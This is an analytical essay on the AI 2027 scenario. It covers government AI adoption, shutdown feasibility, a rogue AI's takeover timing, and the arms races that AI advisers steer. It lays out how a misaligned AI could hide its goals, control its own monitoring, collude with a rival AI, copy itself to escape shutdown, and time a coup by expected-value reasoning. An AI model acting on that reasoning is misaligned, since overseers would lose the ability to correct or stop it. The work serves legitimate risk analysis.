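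### How officials use AI now

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that it was available to all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, at first with a version of Google's Gemini. The site handles unclassified material, including some that the government restricts. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

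Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The War Department's February 2026 release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, reported over one million users in two months. The Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), counted over 1.6 million by 23 June. In late September, a senior official said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department has about three million personnel.

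These numbers measure how many people use the site, but not how much they rely on it. CDAO also reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user entered between 12 and 62 prompts in half a year, or at most two or three a week. Use has probably become heavier since, but in June it was far less than the hours a day that officials spend with Agent-5.

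Around the start of September 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its AI system. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the ChatGPT version supports unclassified work on documents in areas such as planning, policy and logistics. Lopez also reports that having three models lets users get "a first, second and third opinion". Officials in AI 2027 lack that choice, though a choice of models is less useful if the three learned from similar data and share the same mistakes.

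*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials who use GenAI.mil to write reports for the legislators who oversee them. Since June, staff have also used the site to search more than 50,000 defence policy documents, so they may learn the Pentagon's rules from the same platform that drafts their work. Neither practice is sinister, and the search tool probably finds rules that people would have missed. But a misaligned AI used for the same tasks could shape both what officials read and what Congress reads about them.

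The time savings can be large. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* covers a November 2026 talk by Captain Ryan Hetrick, whose team built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The builders chose the tasks and supplied the figures themselves, but a unit that refused savings this large would fall behind other units, as the holdouts do in AI 2027. The Army has also built a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures. It saves senior recruiters time, but newcomers may learn less from them as a result.

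Outside the military, federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits the government for Congress.)

Checking AI output is mainly left to the user. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it produces, although the War Department also tells them that Gemini's connection to Google Search helps to "ensure outputs are reliable". Draft British guidance tells civil servants to check AI output and makes them responsible for the final result, according to LB.ua's *Британський уряд закликав чиновників "не дякувати" штучному інтелекту* (2026). Such rules make it clear who is to blame for a mistake, but they do less to catch it if the person signing off can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

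The Pentagon office for responsible AI is also short of people. In October 2026, GAO reported that the office had filled three of its ten posts as of February (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, and the council that coordinates them had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring. In AI 2027, Agent-5 has to outwit its overseers, which would be much easier if the oversight office were this understaffed.

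### A loyal adviser for each decision-maker

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Most of the post concerns disease and hacking, but he also proposes a defence against persuasion.

Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A superintelligence trying to persuade someone would then face a person helped by a slightly less intelligent AI analyser. He points to a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans for suspicious links and rumours on the user's phone, and he expects demand for protection against scams to create a market for more such tools. He concedes that getting everybody to use them within AI 2027's short timeline would be very hard. Because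 a few people make the important decisions in the scenario, he would first equip politicians, civil servants and programmers at the AI companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

The proposal fits the persuasion experiments fairly well. An assistant that cut a 300-word message to 50 words and marked the false claims would directly counter the volume of information that makes current AIs persuasive. It would help less against accurate but selective advice, which is how Agent-5 mostly steers politicians. People also tend to prefer an AI that agrees with them, so they might soon turn off an assistant that kept contradicting a charming adviser.

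Kokotajlo replied the next day in the LessWrong discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). His main objection is that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He allowed that academics or a minor company might work out how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but said that would be too late, and that OpenBrain and Agent-5 might sabotage the work with regulation and distractions. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the loyal analysers before Agent-5 can undermine them.

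This reply is strong if the analyser has to be nearly as intelligent as Agent-5. But a much weaker analyser might still help, as Agent-3 did when it found evidence against Agent-4, though that evidence didn't convince the committee.

Lifland addresses that problem in the same discussion. He thinks it matters more whether humans can work out how to evaluate alignment in 2028 than whether they can build an aligned human-level AI. If officials had a reliable test of loyalty, they could apply it to Agent-5 directly. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably keep humans from discovering one. Having to do so might seriously constrain AIs that were only somewhat smarter than humans, especially if they had already learned to read their own internal workings and had to hide the method for a long time.

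Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, doubts that people build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some develop while using chatbots. He was answering the general hope that defensive AI will keep ahead of destructive AI, and had not yet read Buterin's post. The chatbot example shows that a harm can spread before anyone has a remedy, but there was little money in preventing these delusions. Fraud costs banks and their customers money, so defences against it have buyers, and officials could adapt those tools, though they would have to do so before Agent-5 arrived.

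Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argued that officials could at least find out whether their AI was holding back on defences. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising ideas and have human experts separately draw up another 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious, and the company could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list reforms that would keep OpenAI from gaining too much power, and the company probably isn't doing the best of them, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intent. Agent-5 could similarly fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

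Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that OpenBrain has far more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. He thought pressure from the company would have a substantial effect if the entire company wanted the defences. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the company also distrusted Agent-5, but he had been imagining that its leaders trusted Agent-5 and a few junior employees were suspicious. If Kokotajlo is right, officials would need Buterin's analysers while they still had doubts about OpenBrain's AIs.

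## Why December 2027 is the last chance to stop it

AI 2027 calls December 2027 probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. There is no robot army yet. People still run the power stations and the armed forces, and they could probably switch Agent-5 off if they tried.

A shutdown requires a working switch and someone who has the authority to use it and wants to. In December 2027 the switches work, but the people with authority are OpenBrain's leaders, the Oversight Committee and the President, who don't want a shutdown because the economy is booming and they would hate to lose their AI adviser. Some researchers and members of the public are worried enough to want one, but nobody in charge listens to them. A worried engineer might cut the power to one building, but colleagues would restore it within hours and the engineer would permanently lose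 access to data centres.

In AI 2027, the government and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. Nobody uses it in the race ending, even after the October evidence against Agent-4. By November, the alarm would have to come from monitoring done by Agent-5, the AI that the system is supposed to stop.

### Where the idea comes from

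Kokotajlo (2020) made this argument long before AI 2027. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That could be years before any AI is visibly in charge. He was thinking partly of career planning, since someone who spends six years qualifying to work on AI safety will be too late if the chance to change anything disappears after four, even if the takeover itself is a decade away.

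Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while humans still seemed to be in control. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In another, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. He also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made a similar point about climate change. Ord said that because the effects are delayed, people should focus on the time when they can still act.

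AI 2027 uses the first two examples almost directly. Fear of DeepCent decides the October vote, and in 2028 the AI economy becomes too profitable to stop. The scenario makes less use of the third, since Agent-5 wins over officials mostly with good advice.

The 2020 definition is about a particular group of people, and different groups can reach the point of no return at different times. OpenBrain's safety researchers reach it in October 2027, when they lose the vote and can only write more memos. The President reaches it later, because he could still order a shutdown in December if he changed his mind. AI 2027's date is for humanity as a whole, so it should be the date when the last group with a real chance loses it. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline gradually over several years, in which case any single month is a simplification.

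### Who holds what, from 2027 to 2029

Nobody attempts a shutdown in the race ending, so the last column of this table is an inference from the rest of the story. AI 2027 gives few dates within 2028, so the division between the two middle rows is approximate.

| Date | Data centres | Weapons | Factories | Public opinion | What a shutdown would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | OpenBrain owns its data centres, and people can cut the power | People command them, including nuclear weapons | People own and run them | Optimistic; most people dismiss the warnings | An order from OpenBrain or the President, and staff who act before Agent-5 can react |
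| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power | Commanders start taking humans out of the loop | Mostly human, with the first zones planned by AI | Agent-5 is on public release, and people like it | The same order, at the price of an economic shock and weakness towards China |
| End of 2028 | As in mid-2028 | Agent-5 is deep inside the armed forces and supplies their new weapons | Zones make a million robots a month but still use human workers and supplies | Investors and highly paid workers profit from the zones | Cutting off data centres, weapons and zones together, while China's AI keeps running |
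| Late 2029 | Consensus-1 has replaced Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | AI could overpower every human force | Robots fill zones all around the world | Trust grows every week | More force than humans have |

AI 2027 puts the political point of no return at the end of December 2027, after which nobody with the authority to order a shutdown will do so. The physical point of no return, after which a shutdown order would fail, probably comes in 2029, because the robot factories still need people at the end of 2028.

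The ending requires that humans be physically unable to stop the AI by mid-2030, because they would fight back if they could still win. Until they lose that ability, officials must remain unwilling to shut the AI down. If that takes 18 months, they must go 18 months without changing their minds, whatever they learn. For the chance of a successful shutdown over the whole period to stay below 5%, it has to stay below about 0.3% in each month. That is a demanding forecast, because people sometimes reverse themselves within days of a scandal.

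The US presidential election in November 2028 makes it harder to argue that December 2027 is the last chance. The winner takes office in January 2029, when, on this reading, a shutdown would be very damaging but perhaps still possible. The race ending doesn't mention the election. A challenger who had kept away from Agent-5 could win by promising to switch it off, though by then Agent-5 has also made millions of voters richer and advises the politicians who are distributing the money.

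AI 2027 explains why people don't become suspicious again on their own. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case is correct, but it concerns misuse by outsiders, and a disloyal AI would also refuse to help terrorists. When doubters object that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, others reply that the arguments are convincing, and even some safety researchers admit that they were wrong.

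A shutdown in December 2027 would be difficult, and AI 2027 says only that it would "likely" work. The planners would have to hide it from the AI that advises the people who must approve it. A handful of officials could plan it in person and on paper, but they would first have to find one another without asking their AI assistants for help.

### Whether anyone could switch off a rogue AI

Agent-5 is fairly easy to switch off in December 2027 only if people know where it is running. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

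*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American think tank RAND, considers three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world. The country could set off an electromagnetic pulse high above the ground to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release specialised "tool" AIs against the rogue one. RAND found none of these reliable, according to a news summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All would do enormous collateral damage and could provoke nuclear retaliation.

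This bleak assessment applies to a later stage than December 2027. As far as AI 2027 shows, Agent-5 has not escaped by then. It runs on OpenBrain's computers, and the company knows where they all are. Escaping would throw away its main advantage, which is that people keep giving it more computing power and authority. AI 2027 makes the same argument about Agent-4, which stays in its data centre because it expects to win more responsibility there.

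However, if Agent-5 had hidden copies of itself elsewhere, the physical point of no return could come much earlier than the table suggests, even if Agent-5 had no robots. After switching off OpenBrain's data centres, humans would face a long search and would need to find nearly all of the copies. The copies would be much weaker for a while, because they would have lost most of their hardware and their allies in government.

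RAND has also rehearsed the political side, in four runs of an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025). Participants played the US National Security Council's senior committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the President. This is useful practice, but the exercise begins with the attack already under way. Officials in AI 2027 face no such attack until it is too late, so they would need to rehearse a harder decision about whether to give up a very useful AI because of evidence that might be a false alarm.

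Some researchers hope to make attacks fail instead. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about designing safeguards to protect critical infrastructure from a superintelligence. The post notes that such safeguards would also help against a terrorist, a rogue state or an AI company that tried to seize power with an obedient AI. They would make an early coup by Agent-5 less likely to work. But they would do little about the route it takes in the scenario, because officials give it access to the armed forces and industry, so it doesn't have to break in.

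### Why Agent-5 waits

AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027. According to a footnote, it doesn't because it cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny sliver of the universe it could reach. But if a coup failed, humans, who still have nuclear weapons and more physical power, could stop it permanently or hold it back for a long time.

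The size of the sliver follows from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which steadily moves distant galaxies out of reach even for something travelling at the speed of light. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth now could reach places currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The region's volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or three galaxies.

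Suppose that Agent-5 would succeed with probability *p* if it struck now and with probability *q* if it waited a year. After a year's wait, the prize is smaller by one five-billionth. Waiting is therefore better if

*q* × (1 − 1/5,000,000,000) > *p*.

Even if *p* is close to 1, *q* has to exceed it by only about one in five billion, which is slightly less than the chance of tossing 32 heads in a row. If *p* is 50%, half that improvement is enough. Ord makes the same comparison for a human civilisation deciding when to set out, and concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion.

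The wait in AI 2027 lasts about two and a half years, so Agent-5 loses one part in two billion of the galaxies it could reach, or seven or eight galaxies. If a coup in December 2027 had a 90% chance of success and the betrayal in mid-2030 had a 99.9% chance (both figures are invented), waiting would raise Agent-5's chance by 9.9 percentage points, a gain about 200 million times as large as the loss. Even a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies.

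A delay also wastes the light that stars give off in the meantime. Ord thinks this loss would be insignificant for a civilisation that could use a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, because starlight is such a small part of that energy. His figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that this is not settled.

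The calculation also assumes that Agent-5 values a galaxy reached later as much as one reached sooner, but an impatient AI might not. If it valued everything 5% less for each year of delay, a 99.9% chance in two and a half years would be worth the same as about an 88% chance now, so it would prefer the 90% chance now. Impatience might matter even more for an AI that thinks fast. The Agent-5 collective experiences a century in the first half of 2028, and at that speed the whole wait would feel like 500 years. An AI that discounted by only 0.1% for each subjective year would lose about 39% of the value by waiting, so it would strike at once.

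But Agent-5 spends those 500 years doing research and gaining computing power, factories and influence, which is most of what Agent-4 wanted. Because its goal is to keep Agent-4 safe, it also has reason to prefer a sure victory to a quick one. An AI with no interest in space would have much the same reason to wait if it expected to lose everything by failing.

### When waiting would be a mistake

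Agent-5 would lose so few galaxies by waiting that it can leave them out of its decision. The decision depends on whether its odds of success improve with time, because each month of waiting also gives people another chance to discover, retrain or replace it, and gives another AI a chance to get ahead.

Under the same invented odds, a coup has a 90% chance of succeeding in December 2027 and a 99.9% chance in mid-2030. Agent-5 should then wait only if its total risk of losing its position before mid-2030 is below about 9.9%, or roughly 0.35% a month over 30 months. If a coup in December 2027 had only a 50% chance, Agent-5 could accept a risk of about 2.3% a month.

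Agent-5 has unusually good reasons to think this risk is small, because it controls both the research that would produce its replacement and the monitoring that would expose its misalignment. DeepCent is three months behind, and by the time its AI becomes a serious rival, the two AIs can make a deal. Most misaligned AIs would be in a worse position. A model that expects its developers to replace it in six months with a successor that has different goals gains nothing by waiting.

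*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a fictional AI, LLM-X, that has not worked out how to pass its goals on to a successor and decides that designing one is too risky. It flees instead, and some commentators conclude that humans are at war with a network of rogue agents. Agent-4 faces the same problem in autumn 2027 but secretly solves it, which allows Agent-5 to be patient. If passing on goals turns out to be very hard, the first misaligned AIs will probably act early, while they are weak and likely to fail.

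An early coup attempt by Agent-5 would be dangerous, but probably better for humanity than the patient route, because a failed attempt would give officials the proof they lack in AI 2027. Critics of the scenario may argue that somebody would surely catch Agent-5 within two and a half years, but if so, Agent-5 would probably expect this too and strike sooner. The objection makes the quiet handover of 2028 and 2029 less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. They would face a coup that was less likely to succeed, at a time when they still had the means to resist.

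### The pauses of 2026

In AI 2027, warnings never lead to a lasting halt. Real companies have since had warnings too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents broke into outside systems, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a company in a race will ignore any warning. Both companies have strong competitors, and stopping work sets them back. People who had stopped once might find it easier to stop again, since they would have a procedure and some idea of how much it would set them back.

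But the warnings were much clearer than the ones in the story. A break-in has a victim and can leave traces on computers that the AI company doesn't control, so people can discover it without knowing what the AI was thinking. OpenBrain's committee, by contrast, has noisy probe readings and an odd result from one experiment, and each of these has an innocent explanation. The companies' response to a proven intrusion is therefore only weak evidence of how they would respond to a memo about uncertain findings.

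The systems in these cases were also caught. An intrusion that nobody noticed could not have led to a pause, so we can't tell from a record of pauses how many warnings people missed. This matters for December 2027 because Agent-5's strategy is to avoid anything that would look like an incident. The 2026 cases are more like Agent-4's, which was careless enough to leave evidence, and they make the 6–4 vote look somewhat less inevitable than it does in the story.

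A company can shelve a model's release for safety reasons and still use the model for its research, so shelving a release is a different decision from the one the committee faced. In the scenario, the danger comes from OpenBrain using Agent-4 internally to design its successor, and it would exist even if Agent-4 were never released. That successor, Agent-5, is already advising the government months before the public can use it.

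The condition for ending a pause also matters more than its length. A pause can become a lasting halt if outsiders must first confirm that the fault is gone and they aren't satisfied. If the company restarts once its own tests no longer show the fault, it is close to repeating OpenBrain's quick fixes of October 2027. A much better test of AI 2027's premise would be a case in which a company stopped using its best model *internally* for months, on inconclusive evidence, while a rival caught up.

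## How an arms race puts AI in charge of weapons and industry

At the end of 2027, the American government trusts Agent-5, but people still command the weapons and run the factories. During 2028, they hand much of this control to Agent-5 because American commanders come to believe China is about to overtake the United States.

### Two warnings that come true

In AI 2027, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can counter these threats. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries rush to build factories that AI plans and directs.

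A human is "in the loop" if a weapon can't fire until a person approves the target, "on the loop" if it can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it fires with neither approval nor supervision. AI 2027 doesn't specify which decisions the commanders give up, but a footnote lists some possible weapons. They include a fleet of undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once, and a small attack drone that needs no signal from its operator, who therefore may have no way to call it off. The footnote also says that Agent-5 analyses intelligence and advises on command, because it beats every other American strategist in wargames. Agent-5 therefore both recommends the weapons and interprets the evidence on whether America needs them.

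Commanders have a legitimate military reason to agree to let AI fire without human approval. If 1,000 drones attack a base and one operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take almost three hours. A hundred operators would still need 100 seconds. An army that insists on human approval could lose to one that doesn't, so a general who believes the warning about China will find it hard to keep requiring it.

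Each warning is also partly true. China really is building new weapons. Its own AI recommended them and can justify them by citing the American programme that Agent-5 recommended. If an American analyst distrusts Agent-5 and orders satellite photographs, they will show real factories, which makes Agent-5 look more reliable.

In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, although America went on building its own. Better evidence wouldn't end the 2028 scare in AI 2027, because in that scenario the Chinese weapons exist.

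Agent-5 does not mention its secret agreement with DeepCent-2 to support each other's interests against humans. In AI 2027, the two AIs make this agreement before the build-up begins. Agent-5 is very cautious, and a war between two nuclear powers could destroy its data centres. The agreement makes it much safer for Agent-5 to encourage both sides to arm.

### Why both sides arm when neither wants to

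Political scientists call this situation a security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer, which makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too. The scores in the table below are invented, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | America 10, China 10 | America 0, China 8 |
| **America arms** | America 8, China 0 | America 4, China 4 |

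Both countries do best if neither arms. Arming alone gives a country some advantage, but it is expensive and dangerous, so it scores only 8. A country does worst if it holds back while the other arms.

The officials competing for a post in Agent-5's first months in government did better by using it whatever their rival did. Here, America's best choice depends on what it expects from China. If *p* is the probability that China arms, holding back is better for America when

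10(1 − *p*) > 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*,

which means when *p* is below one third. At 20%, holding back is worth 8 points and arming 7.2. At 40%, holding back is worth 6 and arming 6.4. A change of 20 percentage points in a single intelligence estimate is therefore enough to start the American build-up. China makes the same calculation about America, and once both have started, each is right to continue. They end up with 4 points each when they could have had 10.

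Governments in this position can still avoid an arms race if they find ways to lower *p*, such as inspections, hotlines and honest spies. The outcome where each country gets 10 points is also stable, because a country that is confident its rival won't arm has no reason to arm itself.

### When the advisers gain from the build-up

Now suppose both governments get their estimates of *p* from AIs that want the build-up. The governments do best if neither country arms, but each AI scores 0 in that case, 5 if one country arms and 10 if both do, because AIs will control the weapons and factories.

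Defence contractors also gain from arms races, and they have exaggerated threats before. But contractors don't run the intelligence services or advise the diplomats, and American contractors don't coordinate with Chinese ones.

Agent-5 can mislead the generals without inventing any Chinese weapons, by reporting every new missile and giving less attention to signs that Beijing would like to stop. It can also exaggerate what America would gain by arming alone. If commanders valued arming alone at 12 points, they would arm regardless of what they expected China to do, so no reassurance from Beijing would change their minds. Agent-5 already prepared them for this in November 2027, when it offered the Oversight Committee a decisive victory in the arms race.

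The table also omits the possibility that the weapons will obey Agent-5 instead of the generals. Suppose officials score an AI takeover at −100 and think arming carries a 5% chance of one. Even against an armed China, arming is then worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100, or −1.2, which is worse than the 0 for holding back. A fairly small doubt about Agent-5's loyalty would therefore be enough to stop the programme. This assumes that America avoids the danger by holding back, but if China's AI is also disloyal and has an army, holding back removes only part of the risk.

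The plan is vulnerable to people on the two sides comparing their AIs' advice. If an American general and a Chinese general each learned that the other's AI had proposed the same build-up for the same reason, both might start to question it. AI 2027 doesn't describe such a conversation, which would be difficult to arrange during an arms race, particularly if each general relied on his AI to judge whether the other could be trusted.

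### Whether profit could do the same job

Agent-5 can point to the arms race as a reason to build quickly, keep the work secret and waive ordinary rules. Other motives could lead people to do some of this too. OpenBrain has been in "twin arms races" since late 2025, one against China and one against its American competitors. In 2028 Wall Street also invests trillions of dollars in the new zones, and most of the new factories make equipment for more factories rather than weapons.

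| What Agent-5 needs | Rivalry with China | Profit | Competition between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strong reason | Strong reason | Strong reason |
| Secrecy | Governments can classify the work | Trade secrets only | Trade secrets only |
| Waived rules | Governments can cite an emergency | Possible through lobbying, but slower | Possible through lobbying, but slower |
| Control of weapons | Commanders ask for it | Little reason | Little reason |

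Profit would probably be enough to get the factories built, though neighbours, unions and environmental groups would have more chances to delay them. Profit is much less useful for getting weapons, since a company can't put its AI in charge of an army just because it would be profitable. With enough robots, Agent-5 might eventually build weapons in secret, but it would have to hide them from inspectors and its own human workers, which is the kind of risk it tries to avoid.

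So other causes could take the place of rivalry with China in the argument, but they would act more slowly. That would give officials more time to change their minds while they could still stop Agent-5 by force.

A different threat might also be enough. In September 2026 Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a memo to get defences against drones to American troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he wants legal reviews of these weapons finished within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

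This is a sensible response to a real danger, since slow approvals can get soldiers killed. The memo doesn't change the rules on using counter-drone weapons in operations. But it shows that a government that feels threatened will treat caution as a disadvantage, even without a superintelligence suggesting it.

### American and Chinese rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, but senior officials have to review many of them before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. In AI 2027, Agent-5's warning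 about China would make a strong case for a waiver.

People also disagree about which weapons the policy covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. If people don't agree on which systems count, commanders can gradually take humans out of the loop without anyone deciding to.

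The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and told the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. He also argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment. American commanders in AI 2027 reach the same judgement in 2028. By then misalignment is more dangerous, because Agent-5 is deliberately pursuing a plan, while a badly aligned model in 2026 is mostly an unreliable tool.

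That strategy also called for contracts that allow any lawful use, which led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though he didn't rule out using AI in them later. In February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said had similar limits.

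The dispute is evidence that an AI company can refuse a military demand, even when refusing seriously harms the company. It also shows that one refusal achieves little if the government has other suppliers. In the scenario, OpenBrain has no American rival of similar quality, so its refusal would matter far more, but its leaders want the military work.

Since then the Pentagon has started to build an organisation around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the newest of which is Space Command, created in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare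 Command* (2026). A dedicated command could lead to more careful use of these weapons, because its staff would understand how they fail, but its budget and their careers will depend on there being more of them.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system wherever AI supports military decisions. Independent review would be the hardest of these to achieve in AI 2027, because Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it.

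China's stated policy is also that humans should remain in control, but its definition of an unacceptable weapon is narrow. In papers for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China has listed several features that such a weapon must have, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. A drone swarm that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not meet this definition. The Chinese armed forces openly plan for what they call "intelligentised" warfare. Outsiders know less about China's weapons reviews than about American ones, which makes it easier for an adviser in Washington to raise *p*.

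### Language models in war games

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether the models escalate conflicts. The early studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are mostly of historical interest. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 turns and chose actions ranging from diplomacy to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

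That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have been calmer. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between America and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models often made the same choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

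In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly.

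The 95% figure, though alarming, comes from Payne's games, which were about nuclear crises from the start, so it doesn't mean that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war 95% of the time. No lives were at stake, and the models may have played the scenarios as games or imitated the strategists and thrillers in their training data. They also acted as commanders, whereas an adviser in the Pentagon has to convince people who would face the consequences.

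None of these studies tested the scenario in AI 2027, where two AIs secretly cooperate while the governments they advise arm against each other. But they make it easier to believe that officials would have no particular reason to be suspicious when Agent-5 recommends a build-up. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 recommend one because it serves their plan, but the models in Rivera's study began arms races without any such plan, so officials could already be used to hawkish advice from ordinary models.

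A merely hawkish AI would create a different danger, because it might start a war that neither side wanted. A war in 2028 could destroy the data centres and chip factories that any takeover depends on.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The strongest evidence against this part of the scenario is that the American and Chinese governments have started talking about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at the first formal talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

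Interest revived in 2026, when the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September, American officials proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. They kept chip export controls, which had derailed the meeting in Switzerland, out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

After that month's summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and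 competition* (2026).

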